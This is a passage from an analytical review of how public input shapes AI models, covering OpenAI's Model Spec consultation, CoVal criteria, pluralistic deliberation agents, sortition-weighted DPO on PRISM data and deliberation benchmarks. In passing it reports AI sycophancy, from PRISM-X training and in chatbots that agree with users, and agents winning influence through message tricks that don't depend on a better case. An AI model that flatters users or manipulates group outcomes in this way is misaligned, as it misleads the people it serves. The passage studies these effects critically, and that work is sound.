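| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted: the new wording makes clear that the Spec allows it whatever the politician, party or campaign |
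| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until the company had done more research and product work |

In these examples, OpenAI made the changes the public asked for when they clarified an existing policy. It did not make the two changes that would have made the models more permissive, although many participants wanted them. OpenAI argues that participants judged single answers and had no reason to consider what would happen if millions of people received tailored political messages. That is a fair point about the study, but a balanced briefing and a discussion could have raised this risk with participants. The company itself says that more consequential changes need more deliberation and expert input. It did not ask participants whether its final proposals matched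 what they had meant.

An amendment to the Spec can affect a model because OpenAI trains and evaluates its models against the document. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes and that staff from many departments approve them. It also acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training lags behind new versions. The August 2025 results predate the amended Spec, so they do not test whether the public's changes affected a model.

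### Criteria in the participants' own words

The criteria that participants rated and wrote became a separate dataset. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI cleaned about 15,000 of them, covering 986 prompts. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version is easier to apply but removes these conflicts, because it keeps only up to four compatible criteria for each prompt.

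In the full version, a criterion's influence is its average rating, from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 8 counts for 8 × 2 = 16. Nobody else saw the criteria that participants wrote themselves, so one that its author rated at 10 counts for 10, even if it would have persuaded the whole group.

To test the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people, some of them new to the project, to rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, and the scores matched the group's average ranking in about 75% of comparisons. So the criteria describe the group's overall preferences fairly well and individual members' preferences less well. The short version of the criteria did as well as the full one on both measures, which suggests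 that the minority criteria added little to these predictions. This is a weak reason to discard them if the aim is to record disagreements.

Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to score existing models, including several from the GPT-5 family. A developer could also use the scores as a training reward, but the researchers present them as a diagnostic tool. They warn that a higher score is not always better, because the criteria include the participants' biases.

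### Agents that take part on people's behalf

All of these processes require people's time, which is limited. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether AI agents could deliberate for people who would otherwise be absent. The agents worked from prompts and interviews, and their discussions produced policies, but the researchers did not train a model on the results.

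In early trials with simulated citizens, the agents drafted policy statements, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because everyone already agreed. To make agreement harder, the researchers had the agents divide a budget among four priorities, including data consent and limits on government surveillance, so that more money for one meant less for another.

The main experiment had 746 American participants, each of whom tried three processes on different topics and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10.

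| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The participant debated with four AI agents playing other citizens | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | An agent interviewed the participant, then debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

Most people preferred to take part themselves. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire, but on the ratings in the table, the agents closed only a little over half of the gap.

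Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, and differences in accuracy explained almost none of their preference for direct discussion. Some complained that they had no control after the interview, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". People apparently want something from taking part that an accurate representative doesn't provide.

The participants who spoke for themselves also changed their preferred budgets slightly more, by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. There was no control group, so it is unclear how much of either change came from the discussion.

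"Direct" discussion here also meant talking to machines. No participant deliberated with another person, so the study can't show how the agents compare with a citizens' assembly. When the researchers asked participants to compare the agents with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly, but the participants had to imagine the human discussion.

Before involving people, the researchers ran 5,947 simulated discussions to see what gives an agent influence. They measured how close the final budget came to the one the agent's simulated citizen wanted. If a citizen wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each priority, the differences add up to 40 points. Half of that is 20, so the similarity is 80 out of 100.

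Agents had more influence when their citizens told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact figures. They also had more influence when they spoke later, and agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more than those based on the four alternative models. Arguing from logic rather than personal stories made no detectable difference. None of these advantages depends on having a better case. A participant who knew about them could gain influence by changing a few words in the agent's instructions, and 80% of the human participants were at least moderately worried about that kind of manipulation.

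## Training on the preferences of a citizens' panel

Developers can also train a model directly on which answers people prefer, without rules or principles. The result depends on who those people are, and most ratings come from whoever signs up for the work. Democratic Preference Optimization, a method published in February 2026, instead chooses raters by sortition, the lottery with quotas used to select citizens' assemblies. The study appeared again at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*.

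The researchers did not convene a panel. They drew one from people who had already rated chatbot answers for another project, each working alone.

### The ratings

The ratings come from PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected from 1,500 online workers born in 75 countries (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). PRISM is one of the few preference datasets that record each rater's background, which sortition requires.

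Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The participant then continued the conversation with the top-rated model, which gave two answers to rate at each turn.

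If someone rates one answer 80 and another 55, the two form a preference pair for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Four answers with different scores yield six pairs. The researchers obtained 57,750 pairs from 1,394 raters, about 41 per rater.

Participants rated answers to messages they had written themselves, so the choice of raters also affects which topics the data covers. Kirk and colleagues found, for example, that older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did.

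### The lottery

The researchers set quotas on seven attributes, including religion, to match the US adult population. They used LEXIMIN, an algorithm for selecting citizens' assemblies, to draw a panel of 145 raters that met all the quotas.

Quotas can make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of being chosen. Suppose ten people volunteer for a panel of four, eight of them graduates, and the quotas require two graduates and two non-graduates. Both non-graduates are certain to be chosen, while each graduate has a one in four chance. When several quotas overlap, many different panels can meet them, and an algorithm that picks among these panels can leave some volunteers with almost no chance.

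LEXIMIN is an algorithm that selects a panel by lottery from those that meet the quotas. It sets each panel's probability so that the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer is as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It then draws one panel at random using those probabilities. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (2021), Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues tested it on ten real pools of volunteers. In one pool, 312 people volunteered for 35 places, an average chance of 11.2%. The previous algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of no more than 0.32%, and LEXIMIN raised the minimum to 6.7%.

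The panel drawn from PRISM met every quota, but most of its members were not American. PRISM's researchers recruited 56 of the 145 members in the United States, 27 in the United Kingdom and 62 elsewhere. The February study describes this as a compromise to keep the pool large. A British rater can fill an American quota for religion, but may think quite differently from an American of the same faith about guns or health insurance.

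### Hard Panel and Soft Panel

The researchers used the lottery in two ways. The Hard Panel trains only on the 5,737 pairs from the 145 people drawn. The Soft Panel keeps all 1,394 raters and weights each by their chance of being drawn.

Both start from each rater's average loss. If rater *i* supplied *Nᵢ* pairs and ℓᵢⱼ is the DPO loss on pair *j*, then

$$L_i(\theta)=\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\ell_{ij}(\theta)$$

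where θ stands for the model's weights. Dividing by *Nᵢ* prevents people who rated more answers from counting for more. For a panel *P* of *k* people, the Hard Panel minimises *H*, the plain average over its members:

$$H_P(\theta)=\frac{\sum_{i\in P}L_i(\theta)}{k}$$

The Soft Panel minimises *W*, a weighted average over the whole pool, where πᵢ is rater *i*'s chance of selection:

$$W(\theta)=\frac{\sum_i \pi_i L_i(\theta)}{\sum_i \pi_i}$$

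The soft objective equals the hard one averaged over all the panels that the lottery might draw. Rater *i* contributes *Lᵢ*/*k* to the hard loss when selected and nothing otherwise, which happens with probability πᵢ and 1 − πᵢ. The average contribution is therefore πᵢ*Lᵢ*/*k*. Every panel has exactly *k* members, so the selection chances add up to *k*, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[H_P(\theta)\big]=\sum_i \frac{\pi_i}{k}\,L_i(\theta)=W(\theta)$$

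In the pool of ten volunteers, the Soft Panel gives each non-graduate a weight of 1 and each graduate a weight of 1/4, so the two groups have equal influence, as they would on any panel of four. However, the Soft Panel includes all eight graduates at this reduced weight, while a Hard Panel includes only two of them, at full weight.

The equation describes the quantity being minimised. It does not imply that a model trained on one panel will resemble one trained on the weighted pool, because a single panel can differ greatly from the average panel.

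### The test against the public constitution

The researchers trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They updated all the parameters instead of using LoRA adapters, and started from base models, which have learned to predict text but not to act as assistants. For comparison, they trained models on all the PRISM pairs, unweighted ("Full"), and on PRISM's own representative sample of Americans ("US-Rep"). Every trained model received 3,538 updates.

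The test used the 75 clauses that American participants had voted for in Collective Constitutional AI. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each clause, 3,000 in all. It then ranked the five models' answers to each question by how well they fitted the clause, repeating this five times with the answers in a new random order each time. The table gives the average score at each size, with 4 points for first place and 0 for last.

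| Trained on | Raters | Pairs | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Full | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No fine-tuning | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

The models rank in the same order at every size. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the Hard Panel beat Full 61.8% of the time and US-Rep 57.6% of the time. The Soft Panel beat Full 52.0% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. The Soft Panel's lead over Full is real on these questions, but too small for a user to notice easily.

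The researchers combined the rankings in six different ways, and the Hard Panel came first each time, so its lead isn't a quirk of one scoring formula. But all six used the same judgments by GPT-5.2. The model's repeated rankings agreed well, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.78, and it had only a mild preference for longer answers, which won 53.7% of comparisons. These rankings could be consistent and still be wrong about what the public meant by a clause such as "most worthwhile", and no people judged the answers.

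Another difficulty is that training started from base models, which may ramble or carry on the conversation by themselves. The researchers needed stopping rules to keep the models from continuing the conversation. Some of the improvement that GPT-5.2 rewarded may just be better chatbot behaviour, which would help an answer under almost any clause.

### Why the smaller panel won

The Hard Panel's success does not seem to come from representativeness. The researchers proved that the weighted pool meets the quotas, since every panel in the lottery does. If matching the population had produced the gain, the Soft Panel should have gained about as much. At 8 billion parameters, it finished only 0.08 points above Full, while the Hard Panel finished 0.53 points above.

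The researchers suggest that LEXIMIN gives people with rare combinations of attributes a fair chance of selection and treats people with the same attributes alike. These are good properties for a lottery, but each draw still either includes or excludes a person. The Soft Panel uses the same selection chances without depending on a single draw.

The comparison with US-Rep also fits poorly with this explanation. Americans wrote the constitution, yet a model trained on the preferences of 230 Americans did worse than one trained on those of a panel mostly from other countries. However, the Hard Panel had quotas on more attributes. PRISM's American sample was matched only on age, gender and ethnicity, and Kirk and colleagues found that it was still somewhat skewed.

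The researchers trained the models for the same number of updates, so the models with smaller datasets saw each example more often. In 3,538 updates, a model goes through the full dataset twice but sees each Hard Panel pair about 20 times. Training on the smaller datasets also changed the weights more, so the researchers retrained both of those models with fewer updates to match the overall change in the Full and Soft models.

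| 8-billion model | Updates | Average passes through the data | Change in weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 3,538 | 20 | 0.275% | 2.46 |
| US-Rep | 3,538 | 12 | 0.291% | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 3,538 | 2 | 0.235% | 2.01 |
| Full | 3,538 | 2 | 0.240% | 1.93 |
| Hard Panel, shortened | 2,200 | 12 | 0.242% | 2.44 |
| US-Rep, shortened | 2,100 | 7 | 0.236% | 2.12 |

The order stayed the same, which is good evidence that larger updates were not responsible. In any case, US-Rep had changed the most and still lost to the Hard Panel.

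This check does not rule out repetition as an explanation, because even the shortened runs went through their data several times more often than the Soft and Full runs did. Repeating a small dataset can help a lot. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained base models on worked solutions to reasoning problems. With the number of updates fixed, 32 passes through 1,600 examples gave 39% accuracy, compared with 17% for one pass through 51,200. The models trained with more repetition did better partly because they learned to finish their answers.

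*The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024) reports a similar result for open-ended writing. Heavily overfitting a small model to a small dataset raised the share of its long passages that people preferred from 4.9% to 34.4%. Like the sortition study, it used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next word. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) found the effect in two kinds of fiction data and in news.

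Both of those results involve supervised training. For DPO, *Zephyr* (2023) reports that its chatbot fitted the training pairs perfectly after one pass, yet the strongest version was trained on them for three passes. Unlike the Llama models here, that chatbot had gone through SFT before DPO.

Repetition could therefore explain part of the lead that both small datasets had over the large one, but it does not explain the Hard Panel's lead over US-Rep. The Hard Panel scored only slightly lower with 12 passes than with 20, and still well above US-Rep with 12.

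The researchers sampled only one panel, so their results may depend on who was drawn. Their confidence intervals reflect variation in GPT-5.2's rankings, but not how the results might differ with another panel or training run. Using three model sizes doesn't show the effect of the panel if the same 145 people supplied the data for all three, as the study's single set of data counts implies.

When Kirk and colleagues used random groups of 100 PRISM participants to rank the 21 chatbots, the rankings varied considerably from group to group. This is a reason to worry that a panel of 145 could by luck contain unusually careful raters, or people whose conversations covered the subjects in the constitution.

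The choice of pairs can matter even when it isn't based on demographics. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) describes selecting a tenth of the pairs in a dataset by how hard it is for a model to tell the two responses in each pair apart. In more than two thirds of cases, reward models trained on that tenth beat those trained on the full dataset. The Hard Panel also used a tenth of its dataset, selected by different criteria.

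The two panel methods divide by *Nᵢ* to give each rater equal weight, while Full uses unweighted pairs. The Soft Panel's small advantage over Full might therefore come entirely from this weighting rather than from sortition. The weighting probably has a limited effect, since no rater held more than seven conversations, but a small effect would be enough to produce a 52% win rate. It can't explain why Hard beat Soft, because both methods use it.

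The way the software applies weights also puts the Soft Panel at a disadvantage. The software processes pairs in small batches and divides each batch's weighted loss by the batch's total weight to keep updates a similar size. A batch of pairs mostly from low-weight raters therefore has as much effect as one from high-weight raters. With one pair per batch, the weights would cancel completely. The update count implies batches of around 32 pairs, so the distortion is much milder, but it still makes the Soft Panel more like Full in practice than the formula suggests.

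A fair test of sortition needs a control model trained for the same number of updates on the preferences of 145 raters drawn at random without quotas. The February study had no such control. Repeating both the quota and non-quota draws ten or twenty times would show whether quota panels do better on average. Adding per-rater weighting to Full would answer the other question.

The ICML version adds other panel sizes, other weighting functions and a second dataset, and concludes that the benefit is "dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel gave the best result on PRISM, while the Soft Panel was more competitive where selecting a panel meant throwing away much better data. One would expect this if the quality of the selected pairs matters at least as much as whom they represent.

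### How much the choice of raters matters

Independent evidence suggests that raters' identities matter. Kirk and colleagues simulated groups of PRISM participants choosing one chatbot for everybody. Larger representative groups mostly chose chatbots that the population rated higher, and all-male groups tended to choose worse for everyone else. In the American data, a group of 100 white participants chose better for the population as a whole than a representative group of 100 did, but worse for non-white people. An average score can therefore improve while a minority is worse off, and the sortition study reported only overall scores.

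*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on feedback from different groups, using 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people. Models trained on feedback from liberals scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness and toxicity than those trained on feedback from conservatives. The difference between models trained on women's and men's feedback was 3.4 points. Technical choices had larger effects. Keeping raters' disagreements in the data reduced toxicity 53% more than training on the majority's verdict.

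In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025), training on small human samples at least halved the distance between models' answers and people's. But demographically balanced samples did not consistently bring the models closer to minority groups than random samples did, and the models still matched white participants best.

In PRISM, people's tastes overlap a good deal. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* that participants rated longer answers higher and refusals lower, whatever they had said they valued. Personal information about a participant improved predictions of which answer they would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of raters in general improved them by 1.11 points.

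*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back to try models trained on the PRISM data. Participants preferred a Llama model trained by DPO on everyone's ratings to the standard version, and tailoring it to their own past ratings added very little. The training also made the models wordier and more sycophantic. If an individual's own ratings make so little difference, reweighting the pool by demographics is unlikely to make a large one, which fits the Soft Panel's 52% much better than the Hard Panel's 61.8%.

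Better data for an American panel may already exist. The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) includes a balanced group of 350 Americans, chosen with Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm. Panels drawn from such a pool would at least consist of people who live in the country they are meant to represent.

### A panel whose members never met

Flanigan and colleagues designed their algorithm for panels that meet to deliberate on a policy question. The 145 PRISM raters never met, had no briefing papers or experts, heard nobody else's reasons and did not know they would become a panel. Democratic Preference Optimization therefore tests how an assembly selects its members, but not how discussion affects their views.

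Each PRISM rater asked their own questions, so if one asked about abortion and another asked for a recipe, there is no record of what either thought of the other's answers. Members of an assembly, by contrast, all consider the same proposal and can agree, divide or compromise. Training combines the raters' separate judgments into one model, but the raters never took a position as a group.

Many of the recorded preferences may not have been settled opinions either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often make up a preference on the spot when a rating task requires one, especially on questions of value. The paper analyses PRISM and a second dataset, and finds that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Quotas can't correct for this, because even a perfectly representative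 panel can give hasty answers.

Kirk and colleagues note that group deliberation may lead to different outcomes from collecting ratings one person at a time. The sortition study could not have detected such a difference, because neither its training data nor its test included group deliberation. The Americans who voted on the public constitution's clauses had not discussed them with one another, although the researchers describe the constitution as the product of a deliberative process.

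## Testing models against real deliberations

A deliberative poll asks the same people the same questions before and after discussion, a comparison the sortition study lacked. A model trained on a deliberated view should give answers closer to the participants' answers after discussion than to their answers before it. Researchers have begun to compare models with real deliberations, but most of these models were not trained to reflect deliberated views. These results give a baseline that a trained model would have to beat.

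### How chatbots change people's opinions

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tests whether talking to a chatbot moves people's opinions in the same direction as deliberation. It uses 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, with a total of 2,460 participants. The proposals concerned taxes and benefits, voting rules, energy, and the behaviour of AI chatbots.

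The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation with the model. Three quarters discussed their topic, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone. Conversations about the topics lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed.

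The researchers compared each proposal's average change after these conversations with its average change in the original poll. The two were positively associated for the proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and on chatbots (p = 0.01). Among people who had talked about travel, the researchers detected no association (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

A p-value of 0.02 means that chance alone would produce an association at least this strong about 2% of the time, but it doesn't measure how strong the association is. Hewitt and colleagues plot the correlations without stating them in the text, and they point out that noise in both sets of changes makes the association look weaker than it is. Even a high correlation would leave many questions unanswered, as an invented example shows.

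| Proposal | Change in the poll | Change with chatbot A | Change with chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1.0 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Third | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Both chatbots correlate perfectly with the poll. But chatbot A moves opinion only a fifth as far as deliberation did, and chatbot B moves opinion on the third proposal in the opposite direction.

One innocent explanation for the association is that chatbots and briefing papers present much the same facts and arguments. But the models could also share a political lean. All six changed users' opinions in very similar ways, and if they all nudged users toward, say, more support for clean energy, they would match any poll whose participants moved that way for better reasons. The models may also have been trained on reports of the polls, since the organisers had published results from some of them years earlier.

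The travel conversations make it less likely that the association comes from taking a survey twice or simply from using a chatbot. But only about 85 participants per topic discussed travel, compared with about 256 who discussed the topic itself, so the travel group's average changes were noisier and an association would have been harder to detect. Directly testing the difference between the two groups would be more convincing than finding a significant association in one but not in the other.

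Chatbots and deliberation also had different effects on disagreement. In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points. After the chatbot conversations, it had hardly changed (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy may explain the difference, because a chatbot is more likely than a political opponent to agree with a user.

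In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt advise developers not to train models to score well on the benchmark. They regard a zero or negative correlation as a warning, but not a perfect correlation as the goal. A model could move users in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. The benchmark also assumes that a different random sample of the public would have changed its mind in roughly the same way.

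Another reason not to use it for a group-representing model is that it measures the model's effect on users rather than the position the model takes. A model might repeat an assembly's recommendation word for word and persuade nobody, or it could do well without taking any position.

The researchers hope to make the benchmark cheaper by using simulated users for routine checks and recruiting people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. They intend to validate the simulation on experimental data first, though other work suggests that this will be difficult.

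### Models in the role of participants

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) had five models play participants in America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 people. Each prompt described one participant by party, age, income and ten other attributes, and the model answered a survey question as that person. The model answered again with a balanced briefing in the prompt, without seeing its first answer. The researchers call this comparison the Deliberative Polling Diagnostic. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash played all 526 people, and the other three models played 100 each. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions, and the other four models answered 20.

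The largest failures concerned five statements about supporters of the opposing party. The table gives the average change in agreement, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Statement about the other side | Real participants | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| They believe untrue things | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| They aren't thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
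| They have good reasons, though there are better ones against them | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| They look out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |

The real participants became more charitable. GPT-5.1's simulated voters agreed more with all four critical statements, while Gemini's softened far more than the real participants did on three of them. Averaged over the five statements, the change was −0.21 for people, +0.50 for GPT-5.1, −1.36 for Gemini, −1.04 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, −1.42 for Llama 3.3 and +0.02 for DeepSeek V3. Wali and Tayyab conclude that Gemini, Claude and Llama changed in the right direction but five to seven times as much as people did.

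That multiple is too high. The average counts agreement with the fourth statement as hostility, although the statement is a compliment. Participants came to agree with it more, which cancels much of their drop in hostility on the other statements. With the fourth statement reversed, the human average is −0.62 and Gemini's is −1.31, about twice as large. The same correction would probably reduce the figures for Claude and Llama. GPT-5.1 is still wrong after the correction. Its average becomes +0.53, a shift in the opposite direction from the participants'.

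When the researchers also tried replacing the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, GPT-5.1 and Gemini both shifted by −0.75. Wali and Tayyab take this as evidence that political content triggers GPT-5.1's hostility, since the hostility disappeared without it. But the result also casts doubt on the measure, because by the same uncorrected average, the unrelated articles moved the simulated voters more than three times as far as deliberation moved the real ones, and they account for more than half of Gemini's shift with the briefing.

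Wali and Tayyab's explanation is "self-sycophancy", in which a model conforms to its own stereotype of the person it is playing. When they named the parties explicitly, GPT-5.1's partisans became more critical of their opponents (+0.24) and much less critical of their own side (−1.09), which fits this explanation. Gemini's partisans became less critical of their opponents (−0.34) and more critical of their own party (+0.42). The researchers describe Gemini's shift as favouritism toward one's own side, but it is the opposite.

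GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, which matter more to most projects that might train a model on an assembly. It moved in the opposite direction from the humans on 12 of 47 policy questions, compared with four of the five questions about opponents.

The comparison also puts the models at some disadvantage. The real participants had moderated discussions and questioned experts, while the simulated ones read a text and could answer only with a number, and GPT-5.1 ran with its reasoning mode off. Newer models that reason before answering might do better. Simulating discussion by adding other agents' opinions to the prompt did not reliably help. It reduced GPT-5.1's shift to +0.17 but nearly tripled Gemini's overshoot.

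A Korean case gives a similar result. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes agents built from the survey records of real participants in a 2017 deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they studied the materials, and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. In one set of agents, support fell from 47.0% to 44.2% over three rounds of debate. In another, it fell from 69.5% to 45.0%.

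Agents that wrote monologues instead of debating finished slightly closer to the panel, at 45.8% and 47.6%. A forecast that nobody would change their mind would have missed the panel's final figure by about two points, while the debating agents missed it by 14 or 15. This forecast is a useful baseline for any model that is supposed to have learned from deliberation, and it can be hard to beat.

### Do groups of models agree too much or too little?

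*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews results from 1,980 runs in which groups of five agents considered 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, such as climate policy and healthcare. The runs come from the benchmark study *Can LLMs deliberate?* and used models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. In a third of the runs, which served as a control, the agents took a survey twice without discussion. In the rest, they held two rounds of discussion between the surveys.

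In the survey, each agent rated a list of considerations (typically 20 to 40 arguments and values) and ranked several policy options. Flechtner scored the groups with the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which political scientists developed for human assemblies. It measures whether people who think alike about the considerations also want similar policies:

$$\text{DRI} = 1-\frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)}\left|c_{ij}-p_{ij}\right|$$

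Here *c_ij* is the correlation between two members' ratings of the considerations, *p_ij* is the correlation between their policy rankings, and *n_p* is the number of pairs. Two people who rate the considerations similarly (0.8) but rank the policies rather differently (0.3) score 1 − 2 × 0.5, or 0. Two people who disagree about both the considerations (−0.6) and the policies (−0.5) score 0.8, because their disagreement about what to do follows from the one about reasons. A group can therefore improve its score without moving toward consensus.

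In the human assemblies the index rose by about 0.099. In the model groups it rose by 0.029 when the prompt spelled out the norms of good deliberation. When the prompt simply told the agents to deliberate, the rise was smaller and not reliably above zero. The best result was on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. On Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, discussion lowered the score. Yet the models scored almost as high as people (2.94 versus 2.98 out of 4) on an automated measure of discussion quality, which covers things like respect and giving reasons. A transcript that reads like good deliberation is therefore poor evidence that the participants' views have become more coherent.

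Flechtner also measured the average distance between group members' survey answers. It fell slightly in the human assemblies, from 18.8 to 17.6, but rose slightly in the model groups, from about 6.5 to between 6.8 and 6.9.

This seems to contradict the replay by Shao, in which agents starting from real participants' answers to a logic puzzle reached full agreement much more often than the participants had, but the two studies used different measures. Shao counted a group as agreeing only if every final answer was identical, whereas Flechtner measured how far apart the answers were. For example, if four people start at 1, 4, 6 and 9 on a scale and finish at 2, 4, 6 and 8, they have converged, but no two of them agree. If four agents start at 5, 5, 5 and 6 and finish at 5, 5, 6 and 6, they have moved apart, although they are still much closer together than the people are.

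The studies also differed in the agents' starting opinions. Flechtner's agents mostly had no assigned opinions, so they began with similar views because of their similar training, and had little room to converge. Shao gave each agent a particular person's answer, and nearly all the groups began divided.

Finally, the puzzle has a correct answer, which a capable model can often work out. Participants had to decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao checked how much agreement depended on discussion by hiding each agent's messages from the others. In ordinary chat mode, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, so the agents had mostly been influencing each other. In reasoning mode, it was still 91%, because the agents had solved the puzzle separately.

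On questions without a correct answer, agents with assigned views may instead converge too little. Shao tried the same method on a classroom discussion about using AI in hiring. Students with and without job-hunting experience began far apart, and discussion closed most of the gap. The simulated students closed only a third to two thirds as much of the gap as the real students did, depending on their instructions. There were only 20 students, so this is weak evidence.

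Flechtner gave agents viewpoints drawn from real assembly members and found something similar. These groups began further apart than the human ones, at 27.7. Discussion brought their ratings of the considerations closer together but left their policy rankings almost unchanged, whereas in the human assemblies the policy rankings moved more than the ratings. This pilot covered only three topics and 60 discussions.

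How much agents converge depends on where they start and whether the question has an answer they can work out, so there is no single bias toward agreement that a developer could correct for. Developers also have no single human pattern to match, since Goyal and colleagues found that deliberators converged on some questions and diverged on others. People who only took the surveys consistently converged, so a group of models that converges could be reproducing the effect of taking a survey twice.

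The human consensus rate also depends on the scoring. In Shao's 100 groups, it ranges from 24% to 57%, mainly depending on how the analysis treats members who never spoke or never updated their answer. Agents almost always speak, so researchers have to decide how to score these members before comparing human groups with agent groups.

Single models come closer to people than groups of models do. Flechtner reports a separate study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri, who compared the survey answers of 54 models with people's answers after deliberation in 24 cases. The models averaged 0.18 on the index and the people 0.34, but only 23 of the 54 models did consistently worse than people. Newer models and reasoning models had no clear advantage. None of the models had been fine-tuned for the task or given access to the discussions, so training might narrow the gap.

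### Summaries and minority opinions

Developers who train a model on an assembly's papers will often work from summaries, which AI may well have written. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* introduces DeliberationBank, a dataset for checking whether such summaries are fair. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five language models summarise samples of them. Then 4,500 other people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for making policy.

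The researchers trained DeliberationJudge on these ratings through supervised fine-tuning of DeBERTa, a compact language model. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, DeliberationJudge produces four scores, which matched people's scores better than those of general-purpose models did. It takes about 0.03 seconds per judgment, so it can check a summary against every contributor's opinion separately. The researchers used it to test 18 models. Summaries improved as the models received more opinions, but stopped improving after about 100.

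To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked the contributors whether most Americans would disagree with them. Summaries represented contributors who said yes less well than the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall score.

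The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, such as one from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha. The gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When they split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, the gap was at most 0.002, so the minority's size doesn't explain the gaps. The two kinds of minority overlapped by less than 10%. People often feel outnumbered when they aren't, and people with rare arguments often don't know their arguments are rare, so a developer who looks for only one kind of minority will miss most of the other.

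DeliberationJudge produced all of these minority scores, and its correlation with individual human ratings is only about 0.48. If it is poor at matching unusual opinions to the sentences that cover them, its scores will show a gap even when the summary is fair. The 0.48 is also favourable, because the researchers split the ratings at random and each summary had six ratings, so most of the test summaries were almost certainly in the judge's training data too. Asking the minority contributors to rate the summaries would settle whether the gap is real.

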